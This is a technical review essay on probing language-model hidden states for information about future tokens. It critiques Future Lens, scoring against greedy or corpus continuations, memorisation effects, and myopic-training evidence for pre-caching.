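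The fixed prompt had both the transplanted state and the supplied token at $N=1$, yet did no better than the bigram model. The supplied token alone is therefore unlikely to account for the learned prompt's 48.4% unless the learned prompt makes GPT-J better at using that token. Training on 10,000 Pile positions could have this effect by tuning the prompt's ten vectors so that GPT-J continues any supplied word in the manner of Pile text.

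The linear maps offer cleaner evidence about a single hidden state. The better one reached 29.2% at $N=1$, nine points above the bigram model. Pal and colleagues don't specify whether the bigram model predicts "York" from "in" or from "New". If it uses "New", it has information that the linear maps lack, and the gap might be larger against a baseline without that information. They give no baseline at $N=2$ or $N=3$, where the linear maps score between 15% and 19%, so it is hard to tell how much of that score comes from common tokens such as commas.

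The two linear maps score almost the same from $N=1$ onwards, and Pal agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that linear methods had therefore extracted nearly all they could. The result at $N=0$ gives some reason to doubt this. GPT-J's own output layer computes the next token from the final hidden state almost linearly, but the direct vocabulary map reached only 85.7%. The map was probably trained on too few examples to fit its 206 million weights, and the linear scores at longer distances may be too low for the same reason.

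The learned prompt also had lower surprisal, averaging 4.5 at $N=1$ against 8.8 for the fixed prompt and 14 to 15 for the linear maps, so GPT-J assigned much higher probability to the learned prompt's guesses. Accuracy on later tokens peaked at the middle layers, whereas accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer. Pal and colleagues infer that the middle layers encode later tokens. The supplied tokens are the same whichever layer the state comes from, so they can't easily explain this pattern. That makes the pattern some of the better evidence that the transplanted state contributes to the score.

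### Names, confidence and Marty McFly

The project began with phrases like "New York City", so Pal and colleagues checked whether multi-token names accounted for the result. On these names, the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% at $N=1$, 2 and 3. They describe these scores as similar to or slightly below the overall results, and conclude that information about later tokens is broadly present. At $N=3$, however, the score on names is ten points below the overall result, and they don't report how many test positions involved names. Still, the results count against the idea that the method works only on multi-token names.

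The breakdown by the type of the prefix's last token is less informative. Pal and colleagues state that the learned prompt beat the linear maps for every type, but in their figures it scored 23.3% on capitalised tokens without a leading space, below the direct vocabulary map's 29.2%. Only about 24 of the 1,000 test tokens were of this type, so the difference could easily be chance.

Accuracy varied much more with confidence. Pal and colleagues grouped the predictions at $N=1$ by the model's confidence in its next-token prediction. The learned prompt was right 26% of the time when confidence was below 30%, 57% between 30% and 60%, 77% between 60% and 90%, and 95% above that. They suggest using the method as a practical tool and trusting it when the model is confident. This is sensible advice for someone who only wants a correct forecast. But the pattern is weak evidence of lookahead, because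 a model is most confident where the text leaves few options and any good reader could guess the next few words.

The best-known example has this problem. Pal and colleagues used the learned prompts to build a visualisation, also called Future Lens, that displays four predicted tokens for every hidden state. For the prefix "Marty McFly from", it decodes a state at layer 25 as "Back to the Future". The project page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), says that by the word "from" the transformer "already knows that it wants to say Back to the Future". But anyone who has heard of the film would expect its title there. The visualisation shows that a learned prompt can recover the title from that state, but not that the state makes GPT-J write it.

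### How later studies changed the picture

Pal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model, mostly on English, used a training sample that was tiny compared with GPT-J's own training data, and looked only four tokens ahead. They also note that they had no earlier results to compare with, and they suggest recurrent networks and models that generate several tokens at once as further baselines. They do not mention the filter or the supplied tokens as limits.

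Later accounts of the study differ on basic facts. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) puts the accuracy at 20–40% for up to three tokens ahead, which is below the learned prompt's best results. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) wrongly names the model as GPT-2, but fairly criticizes the whole approach for requiring the researcher to choose the distance in advance. Such a probe can be used to test for information four tokens ahead, but not to find out how far ahead a model looks on its own.

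Research since 2023 supports the more modest claim that a hidden state often carries some information about the next few tokens, but gives less support to the suggestion that information about more distant tokens is common. Ma and Rui's linear probes did no better than token frequencies at predicting Pile text eight tokens ahead. They got far higher accuracy on rhyming couplets, where the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. The rhyme scheme limits the choice of that word in advance, which ordinary prose usually doesn't do.

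*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a similar contrast in chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. At the last layer, a probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two steps. Accuracy held up over longer distances only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. A repeated pattern makes later tokens easier to guess from the prefix, so predictable text could explain the longer range in those tasks.

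*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* examines why a state helps with later predictions rather than whether it does, contrasting pre-caching with breadcrumbs. *ParaScopes* (2025) credits Pal and colleagues with pioneering the probing of hidden states for future tokens, but finds some of the strongest evidence for planning in circuit analysis, which traces the computations that lead to an output.

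The method is still in use. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* adapts the hidden-state map and finds that the late-layer state from which the model chooses between "a" and "an" also predicts the word after the article. The correct article depends on the sound of that word, so here the model needs information about a later token to predict the next one correctly.

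## How can scoring against the model's own continuation mislead?

Scoring a probe against the model's own continuation can exaggerate lookahead, because text written by a model is often easy to predict for reasons unrelated to planning. It can also hide lookahead, because a single continuation is only one of the futures that a hidden state may represent.

### A model that counts by twos

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a model that outputs the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, ... A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model can produce each number without a plan, by adding two to the last one. Suppose the hidden state at "6" records the number 6, because the model needs it to write "8". A probe trained to predict the number four steps later learns to map 6 to 14 and 8 to 16. It would always be right, but it would use only information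 that the model already needs for the next token.

Their other example is a model that always outputs the same token. A probe can predict that token every time without using the hidden state.

Under greedy decoding, every model's continuation is a fixed function of the prefix, so the maximum score is 1.00. That function may be as simple as adding two or as complicated as the model itself. A high score suggests that the probe could learn the function, but not that the model had already computed the continuation.

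A baseline that always guesses the most common token scores as well as the probe on the constant model, which shows that the model's output is easy to predict. Showing the same for the counting model takes a baseline that uses the current token, because the numbers are all equally common. The patterned reasoning tasks in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* may be a milder case of the same problem.

### Loops in greedy text

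Text from greedy decoding often falls into a loop, repeating the same few words. According to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), each repetition in the context makes another more probable. Greedy decoding may therefore stay in the loop until the output reaches its length limit, whereas sampling sometimes draws a different token, which can break the loop.

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) shows that the decoding rule can strongly affect repetition. For one model, a short repeated phrase took up much of the output in 26.6% of cases under greedy decoding and 5.9% under sampling. Replacing two tokens near the start of the repetition lowered these rates to 10.8% and 0.7%.

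Loops make later tokens easy to predict. If a phrase repeats every five tokens, the token three places ahead is the same as the one two places back. A probe can predict it from a hidden state that records only the model's position in the phrase. As an invented example, suppose a probe is right 95% of the time inside loops and 20% of the time elsewhere. It would score about 40% if 26.6% of the test positions were in loops, and about 24% if only 5.9% were.

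This matters most when the hidden states come from far into a generated text. Loops will seldom appear when a probe predicts four tokens past a human-written prefix. How often they appear also depends on the model. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a fallback that models use when they are uncertain what to write next, and that smaller models use more often. *LZ Penalty* (2025) calls such loops uncommon in leading services, but documents one from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the programming tool Cursor.

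Researchers still disagree about why models loop. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetitive training text with those based on copying circuits inside the trained network. Without a settled explanation, the only safe way to know how often a model loops is to count the loops in its output.

### Less varied text from post-trained models

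Post-training also makes a model's output less varied. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an output $Y$ of $N$ tokens, it is

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the whole output. They compared base and post-trained Llama models and found that post-training lowered the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. At the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

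If twelve tokens are equally likely, the branching factor is 12 and the best guess is right 8% of the time. If only two tokens are possible and the branching factor is 1.2, the more likely one has a probability of about 95%. Over four tokens, a branching factor of 12 allows about 20,700 plausible continuations, while a branching factor of 1.2 allows about two.

Post-training doesn't change the ceiling for a greedy target, but it can make the target easier to learn. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training steers models towards stock phrases such as "Sure". If most responses open the same way, a probe can learn the opening from its training data and predict it with little information from the hidden state. One could check for this using token frequencies at the same position in the model's other responses.

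The branching factor also often fell as a response went on. Yang and colleagues substituted prefixes to find out why, and they attribute most of the decline to the model conditioning on its own earlier text. Unexpected text in the context raised the branching factor again.

This seems to contradict Cao, Valiant and Liang, who found that entropy rises when base models write at length. The sampling rule may explain part of the difference. At each step, Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, which removes many of the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues suspect of derailing the text.

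### Probes that imitate the model

A probe can also score well by learning to perform the task itself, as when it does the addition in the counting example. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* warns that probing then overestimates the information in the hidden state.

This risk is greater with greedy continuations than with corpus text, whose randomness limits what even a very large probe can learn. A researcher can also generate as much greedy text as the computing budget allows. Training a large probe on it resembles distillation, which means training one model to copy another.

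One control is to train the same probe on the token vectors that enter the model's first layer. If that probe does equally well, the later hidden states have added nothing the probe can use. If it does worse, the model's computation has helped, although the help may come from features the model needs to predict the next token anyway.

### Sixty guesses at a stranger's height

Several of these problems could arise together in an experiment from Yan, Zhu and Sanborn's *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026). They asked two post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to guess the heights of randomly chosen British adults one after another, in whole centimetres. Each model generated 69 sequences of 60 heights by greedy decoding, each starting with a different height between 151 and 220 cm.

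A comma and a space follow each height, so heights are three tokens apart. The regressions read the hidden state at a comma and predict the token eight places later, which is the third height after that comma. Yan and colleagues fitted a separate regression at each comma in the sequence. They used LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. Their measure of success was

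$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_n$ is the height in sequence $n$, $\hat{y}_n$ is the regression's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average over the sequences. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average.

$R^2$ rose as the models wrote more numbers, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and towards 1.0 for Qwen. In a separate analysis that pooled all positions, $R^2$ fell sharply as the distance to the predicted height grew. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models plan only a short way ahead at first and later keep more closely to their plans.

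Their explanation is Bayesian. A model reading a prompt $I$ in a domain $\phi$ (here, lists of heights) infers a whole response $s$ according to

$$P(s \mid I, \phi) \propto P(I \mid s, \phi)\,P(s \mid \phi)$$

One factor in a model's planned response is the prior, which reflects the sequences that are common in the domain. The other is the likelihood, which measures how well a planned response accounts for the prompt. Yan and colleagues argue that human-written prompts differ from the language a model has internalised, so the likelihood is vague at first and the prior dominates. As the model's own text fills the context, the likelihood becomes more precise and the plan shifts. Hidden states therefore predict later numbers badly before the shift and well after it.

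A second experiment tested whether self-written context reduces bias. The models read 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution and continued with 64 of their own, which then became the prompt for 64 more. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own. But when the true mean was −30, Llama was further off after its own samples, and none of Qwen's seven differences between the two conditions was statistically significant. The experiment didn't examine hidden states, so it isn't direct evidence that either model held a plan.

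A more basic problem with the regressions is that Yan and colleagues describe no held-out test data. They fitted each regression to all 69 sequences and call $R^2$ a measure of "fitting goodness". A hidden state contains 3,584 numbers in Qwen and 4,096 in Llama. With that many inputs, an ordinary regression could fit any 69 heights exactly, even random ones.

The LASSO penalty of 0.3 makes such overfitting harder, but how much harder depends on the scale of the hidden states and the spread of the heights. If the heights had a standard deviation of 10 cm and every dimension of the hidden state had a variance of 1, LASSO would begin to fit random heights at penalties below roughly 4, so a penalty of 0.3 could allow a close fit to pure noise.

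Every regression has the same number of examples, so overfitting explains a high $R^2$ more easily than a rising one. It could still contribute to the rise if the 69 sequences differ more from each other later on, because a fixed penalty restrains the fit less when the target varies more. Yan and colleagues don't report how much the sequences differ.

Loops would explain the rise directly, and Yan and colleagues describe no step to detect or exclude them. They chose the task because the prompt asks for independent guesses, which should limit patterns from one number to the next. But under greedy decoding, the preceding text fully determines each number. Suppose a sequence settles into "175, 168, 182, 175, 168, 182". The third height after any comma is then the same as the height just before that comma, so a hidden state that records the last height predicts it perfectly. A sequence that climbs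 by one centimetre at a time is just as easy to predict. Loops tend to persist under greedy decoding, so more of the 69 sequences would be in one as generation continued, and $R^2$ would rise.

The falling branching factor makes it even harder to attribute the rise to planning. In both Yang and colleagues' measurements and the Bayesian account, a model becomes more certain as it reads its own text. This certainty could make later numbers easier to predict even if the hidden state contains no plan.

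A fairer test would fit the regressions on some sequences and score them on others. It would also run the same regressions on the last few heights in place of the hidden state. If the heights alone predicted as well as the hidden state, the experiment would give no evidence of lookahead.

### Greedy continuations of ordinary text

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that free text may behave differently from lists of numbers. Ma and Rui tested free text from the Pile as a control for their study of rhyme. Their linear probes predicted greedily generated text eight tokens ahead no better than token frequencies did. A probe counted as right if the generated token was among its top five guesses. The experiment used Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, with 1,000 sequences for training and 200 for validation.

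They counted the token frequencies in the models' own completions, so this baseline already allows for words that the models overuse.

The result shows that greedy decoding doesn't make every continuation easy to predict. If many completions had looped, the probes should have beaten the baseline even at eight tokens, so either loops were rare or the probes failed to learn them.

The training set may have been too small for a firm negative result. The validation set had about 21,000 tokens, or about 105 per sequence, so the 1,000 training sequences probably supplied about 105,000 positions. Pal and colleagues trained their linear maps on a similar number, and their vocabulary map, with 206 million weights, already showed signs of too little training. A probe needs one weight for each pair of a vocabulary entry and a hidden-state dimension, which gives Ma and Rui's probes about 780 million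 weights for Qwen, 1.05 billion for Llama and 1.4 billion for Gemma.

Each of the three vocabularies also has more entries than there were training positions, so many tokens never appeared as a target and a probe could not learn when to predict them. Neighbouring positions in one passage share most of their context, so a probe learns less from them than it would from the same number of separate passages. Ma and Rui's margin of error, about half a percentage point, treats 21,000 tokens from 200 sequences as independent. Because their contexts overlap, the true margin is probably wider, and a small advantage over the baseline could have gone unnoticed.

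However, the same kind of probe predicted rhyme words well after training on only 1,000 couplets, so the method can detect a strong signal. Rhyme words are an easier target, though, because they come from a smaller set. The Pile result makes it unlikely that these models' hidden states hold a strong, linearly readable signal about most tokens eight places ahead. A weaker signal, or one that a linear probe can't read, remains possible.

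### When a hidden state holds more than one future

A probe can also fail because it has only one continuation to match. Suppose the model is given "For breakfast she had toast and", and its hidden state represents both "a cup of coffee" and "a glass of juice", with coffee slightly more likely. Greedy decoding produces the coffee continuation every time. Recovering the information about juice therefore never raises the probe's score, and the probe learns to ignore it during training.

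In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues looked for such unused alternatives. They trained small transformers to find paths through a graph. The prompt lists the graph's connections in random order, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. Every graph has two correct paths, such as "1 11 8 2" and "1 17 13 2", and at least one decoy of the same length that leads elsewhere. The paths share no nodes between their endpoints. If the model writes one correct path, the researchers can check whether its hidden states also contain information about the other.

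They measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Hidden states are too large for a direct estimate, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a neural network to compress the states from the whole prompt into one of 256 codes. In the short version of the task, where paths have four nodes, another network gave each path one of 512 codes. They counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated

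$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $Z_A$ is the code for the prompt's hidden states and $Z_B$ is the code for a path.

When a graph has two correct paths, a probe scored only on the path the model wrote would miss the information about the other one. Among the graphs that the model solved, the prompt's code shared 7.60 times as much information with the unchosen correct path as with a decoy. The ratio was 1.45 in the long version, where paths have six nodes. A model trained to predict several tokens at once had a ratio of 6.29, and 1.82 in the long version.

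The drop from 7.60 to 1.45 is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different measures. The long task has too many possible paths to give each its own code, so the researchers averaged the mutual information over the individual nodes of a path. The model also solved fewer of the long graphs (60%) than of the short ones (92%).

To measure how far ahead information extends along the path the model does write, the same study compared the prompt's code with codes for the final-layer hidden states at the generated tokens. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. In the short graph task, the prompt's code held more information about the second node between the endpoints than about the first, so information doesn't always fade with distance.

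Ustaomeroglu and colleagues preferred mutual information to probe scores because those scores depend heavily on how much the target varies. In their example, $X$ has ten equally likely values. One target is always 0, and another equals $X$ half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that reads $X$ makes no errors on the constant target, even though that target shares no information with $X$, but makes many errors on the second target, which shares about 1.66 bits with $X$.

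This is a fair criticism of raw accuracy, but subtracting a baseline's score largely addresses it. A predictor that ignores $X$ also makes no errors on the constant target, so the probe's advantage over it is zero. Xu and colleagues include this subtraction in their definition of usable information. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues object that rescaling the target can change usable information. That happens in regressions with squared error, but the objection doesn't apply to probes that predict tokens, because tokens have no scale.

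Mutual information can also mislead for the counting model. A code that records the current number determines every later number, so the mutual information would be high at any distance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and that they compare values only within one experimental set-up.

The ratios also don't show that the model traced the unchosen path. It may have only encoded relations in the graph, an explanation that *Before the Choice* leaves open for such signals. In the short version, exactly two connections in the list include node 2, and they link it to the last intermediate node of each correct path. A model that encoded which nodes connect to node 2 would therefore have information about the unchosen path without tracing it. No such shortcut exists for a decoy. In the long version, the shortcut reveals only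 one of the four intermediate nodes on each path, so averaging over all four would tend to lower the ratio.

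## How can scoring against the corpus mislead?

Scoring a probe against corpus text can hide lookahead, because the writer often chose a word that the model would not have chosen. It can also exaggerate lookahead, because the model may have memorised the text or the writer may have left clues to what comes next. Similar problems arise when researchers use a model's loss on corpus text to measure how much it prepares for later tokens.

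### One sentence, word by word

In the breakfast example, after "toast and", the text continues with "marmalade before the children woke", while the model would write "a cup of coffee". Suppose a researcher feeds the model the text one word at a time and records its greedy continuation from each point. The continuations in this table are invented.

| Last word read | Next word in the text | Model's greedy continuation |
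|---|---|---|
| and | marmalade | a cup of coffee |
| marmalade | before | with a cup of coffee |
| before | the | leaving for work |
| the | children | bus came |
| children | woke | woke up |

Suppose that at the word "and", the model's hidden state already encodes "coffee" as the fourth word after "and" and steers the three words in between towards it. The corpus text has "children" in that position, so scoring against the corpus marks a probe wrong even if it correctly reads "coffee" from the hidden state.

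After "marmalade", the model's continuation still includes "coffee", but the word has moved from fourth to sixth place after "and". After "before", "coffee" has dropped out of the continuation, and anything the model had computed to predict it goes unused. At "children", the model's top choice matches the text again, but only because three words already supplied by the text make "woke" likely. Scoring against the teacher-forced prediction doesn't help either, because its word for fourth place after "and" is "bus", which appears neither in the text nor in the model's own continuation.

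Against the corpus, a probe that always predicts the model's greedy token scores $P(G_k = X_k)$, the rate at which that token matches the text $k$ places ahead. If they match 20% of the time at four places, a probe that predicts the model's fourth token perfectly scores only 20%. The text can diverge quickly from the model's greedy continuation. If the model's top token matched the text half the time, independently at each position, all four tokens would match only 6% of the time. Pal and colleagues filtered out positions where the model and the text disagreed on the first token, but not those where they first disagreed later.

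More training data cannot make a choice predictable if the prefix leaves it open. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out that people usually know their goal before they find the exact wording, whereas next-token training is based on the assumption that the preceding text is enough to predict each token. The writer of the breakfast scene may have had the children in mind from the start, but a reader who has got as far as "toast and" could not know that.

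### Clues that the writer left

A writer's plan can also make later words easier to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan show this with a path-finding task. Several arms lead out from a central node, and only one ends at the goal. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, and the answer lists the nodes between them. To choose the first node, a model has to work out which arm leads to the goal. For each later node, it only has to look up the connection from the previous one.

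Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on up to 200,000 graphs with teacher forcing. On new graphs, the models chose the correct first node at chance level, or one time in five when there were five arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan then gave them a randomly chosen first node. In nearly every setting, the models followed that arm almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

Suppose a researcher feeds such a model the correct path through a graph with five arms of four nodes each, and probes the hidden state at the first node for the node two places later. The first node and the list of connections determine the answer, so a probe could be right every time. The model would seem to be heading for the goal, although it would have chosen that arm only one time in five. Its teacher-forced accuracy would average 80% per node, but only 20% of the paths it generated freely would be correct.

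The arrangement of the training text causes much of this failure. Thankaraj and colleagues inserted a later part of the path, between special markers, before the first node in some training examples. On graphs with five arms, accuracy in ordinary free generation rose from 20% to 100%.

Stories may have the same structure. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a novel that opens with a conflict, then gives the backstory, then uses it to resolve the conflict. The novelist has to settle the backstory before writing the opening, but a reader who has reached the backstory may be able to guess the ending. A probe that predicts the ending from that point could be relying on the novelist's planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on such novels would learn to deduce endings without learning to plan backstories, and would write contrived stories. They did not test this, but if they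 are right, a model could score well on published novels and still plan its own stories badly.

### Passages the model has memorised

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as encoding particular training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model gives them very high probability. A common test is to prompt the model with the first half of a 100-token training passage and check whether it can reproduce the second half.

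On a memorised passage, the corpus continuation and the model's own continuation are often the same. If the model gives a 50-token continuation a total probability above one half, each token in it also has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding reproduces it exactly. The two continuations then never differ, so the probe's score can't show whether it predicts the corpus text or the model's output.

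Greedy decoding can also miss memorised text. If a model gives 49 tokens of a 50-token passage a probability of 1, but gives the remaining token 0.4 and a different token 0.5 in that position, sampling reproduces the passage 40% of the time and greedy decoding never does. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) therefore measures the probability of the whole passage. It also notes that a longer prefix from the training text can expose memorisation that a short one doesn't. Probing studies often use long prefixes, as Pal and colleagues did.

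If a hidden state contains the next ten words of a memorised licence, it carries information about what the model will write. But the model learned those words as a sequence, so finding them in the hidden state is not evidence that the model can choose later words in advance when it writes new text.

Removing memorised passages from a test set is difficult. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that failing to extract a passage is no evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because models memorise only part of their training data and an extraction procedure may miss some of what they memorised. A model can also reproduce a passage it wasn't trained on. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that a one-billion-parameter model could reproduce and trained a second model on data with every exact copy of them removed. The second model still reproduced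 a significant fraction of the sequences. One reason is that a model can continue some boilerplate perfectly from context alone, such as the endlessly repeated "lorem ipsum" cited in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025).

*LightMTP* (2026) trains language models to anticipate several tokens and tests them with linear probes on a held-out part of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Using held-out text should remove most verbatim memory, but boilerplate and writers' clues remain. The scores also measure how well a hidden state predicts web pages, which may differ from what the model would write.

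Comparing the same probe on memorised and unseen text would show how much memorisation contributes to its score, but published probing studies rarely, if ever, report these results separately. The closest work may be *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), which uses embeddings to predict which upcoming tokens are memorised. It found that memorised tokens mostly come in unbroken runs, so even a few memorised passages could add many correct predictions to a probe's score.

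### Why the tuned lens copies the model

The tuned lens avoids some of these problems for the next token by using the model's output as its target. Belrose and colleagues train it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big]$$

where $q$ is the model's final next-token distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero only if the two distributions match.

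Suppose "marmalade" follows "toast and" 10% of the time in British novels, but the model hasn't learned this and gives it a probability of 2%. If a middle layer records that the text is British, a lens trained on the true next word could learn the connection itself and output 10%. It would predict novels better than the model does, but its output would not reflect what the model had computed. A lens trained to match the final layer should output 2%. Belrose and colleagues also found that the hidden-state directions that most influenced the lens tended to have a large effect on the model's output.

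When a researcher extends this method to later tokens, something has to fill the gap between the prefix and the target. Under teacher forcing, the target becomes $q(\cdot \mid s, X_1,\dots,X_{k-1})$, which changes with the writer's words. The lens sees only the prefix, so the best it can do is average over those words:

$$\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}} p(x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}\mid s)\;q(v\mid s,x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

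With teacher forcing, the model predicts only the last step, and the corpus supplies the words that lead to it. In the earlier A-or-B case, the text has A 60% of the time, and C comes next 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Suppose the model gets only the first step wrong, giving A a probability of 90%. A perfect next-token lens would report 90% for A. Two places ahead, the best teacher-forced lens would give C a probability of 58%, although the model's own samples contain C there 82% of the time.

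That lens would also have a remaining loss of about 0.36 nats, because its input doesn't determine whether the writer chose A or B. Matching the model's distribution therefore no longer removes the writer's influence from the target. To remove it, the researcher has to let the model generate the intervening words.

### Training a model to ignore the future

A probe tests for particular later words. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine asked more broadly whether training makes a model prepare for later tokens at the expense of the current one. Such preparation is called pre-caching, while breadcrumbs are features that help predict the current token and happen to help with later ones too.

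Training can produce pre-caching because the loss at one position also changes what the model computes at earlier ones. To separate these effects, Wu and colleagues treat the weights used at position $i$ as a separate copy, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient that updates the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction. The off-diagonal terms, with $j>i$, change the computation at an earlier position to improve a later prediction. Myopic training deletes these terms. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states through attention, but training no longer adjusts those states to improve later predictions.

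The myopia gap is the increase in loss when a model has to be myopic. A small gap favours the breadcrumbs explanation, and a large one indicates pre-caching. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches a myopic solution under certain conditions, including a strongly convex loss. The loss of a neural network isn't strongly convex, so the proof supports the method only indirectly.

A gap could also be small because a large harm to current predictions almost cancels a large benefit to later ones. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate the harm separately by training a second model that reads the ordinary model's earlier hidden states but uses each position only for its own prediction. The local myopia bonus is this second model's improvement over the ordinary model.

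### Sines and multiplication

The synthetic task mentioned earlier gives the model a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ at each position. The switch is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the model has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)x_n$$

The current output never uses $\sin(10x_n)$, but the next ten may. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine when it reads the number and add up the stored values later. Without pre-caching, it has to compute ten sines at once in its last layer. Wu and colleagues report these losses, divided by $p$:

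| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so myopic training learned very little. Ordinary training succeeded even at $p=0.01$, where about 90% of the sines are never needed.

Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros to a length of either five or ten digits. The extra zeros are trivial to predict, so a model can use those positions for other computation. Padding to ten digits helped the ordinary model, which got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers right. The myopic model's accuracy on the same products fell from 39% to 5%.

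These tasks show that a transformer can learn to prepare for later tokens when doing so lowers its loss enough. They are weaker evidence about ordinary prose, where the features that help predict the next word may already help predict later ones.

### How much preparation does ordinary text need?

Wu and colleagues also trained natural-language models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens from the MS MARCO dataset. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 nats per token and the myopic one 3.40, which is like choosing among 27 and 30 equally likely tokens, respectively. A model given only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier context. The local myopia bonus was only 0.02, which suggests that preparing for later tokens reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on the current one only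 a little. The myopic model did slightly better at the start of a text but soon fell behind.

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on ten million 64-token sequences from the Pile, with either ordinary or myopic training. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two grew with size, and they consider pre-caching non-negligible at 2.8 billion. However, the models had already been through ordinary training, so the gap may partly reflect the difficulty of adapting a trained network to myopic training, which could also grow with size. With such short sequences, the experiment would also miss any preparation for tokens more than 64 places ahead.

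In a 2026 follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn trained small models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is six times the gap for GPT-2, but a difference in method may account for part of the increase. Attention uses learned weights to turn each earlier hidden state into the vectors that later positions read. Wu and colleagues let later losses train those weights, while Rofin and colleagues did not.

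Pre-caching made little difference to grammar in these models. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones. But a feature that tracked a token's position in the story did depend on pre-caching.

Rofin and colleagues describe another source of features that don't help predict the next token, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others. A probe may therefore find information about later words even though the model did not compute it to prepare for them.

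Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested whether making a prediction and storing information for later use compete within one hidden state. They added an extra position after every token to make the prediction and used the token's own position to store the information. On held-out web text, this lowered the loss by 0.042 for a 53-million-parameter model and 0.068 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

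A control indicates that the gap widens with model size because of the extra computation, not because the competition gets worse. Monea and colleagues gave a model the extra position without separating the two roles, and the advantage of separation over this control shrank to about 0.02 at every size. That remainder is close to GPT-2's local myopia bonus, although the two experiments used different text and methods.

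*LightMTP* found a similar trade-off when it pushed models to anticipate more. Next-token predictions eventually got worse as the hidden states became more informative about later tokens.

### Preparation for the text and choice of a word

These language losses are all computed on corpus text, so the myopia gap measures preparation that helps predict what a writer wrote, not whether the model has settled on what it will write itself. After "toast and", the model might usefully record that the scene is a breakfast and that drinks, people and times are all likely to come up. If it prepared only for "coffee", it would do badly whenever the text went on to children or juice. Corpus loss rewards preparing for many continuations in proportion to how often writers use them. That preparation may also help the model generate text, but it doesn't involve choosing one continuation.

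A model could also choose a later word without any pre-caching. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, so even a myopic model could learn to select "orange" early and write "an" because of it. Its hidden state would then meet the definition of an intention even if the myopia gap were zero.

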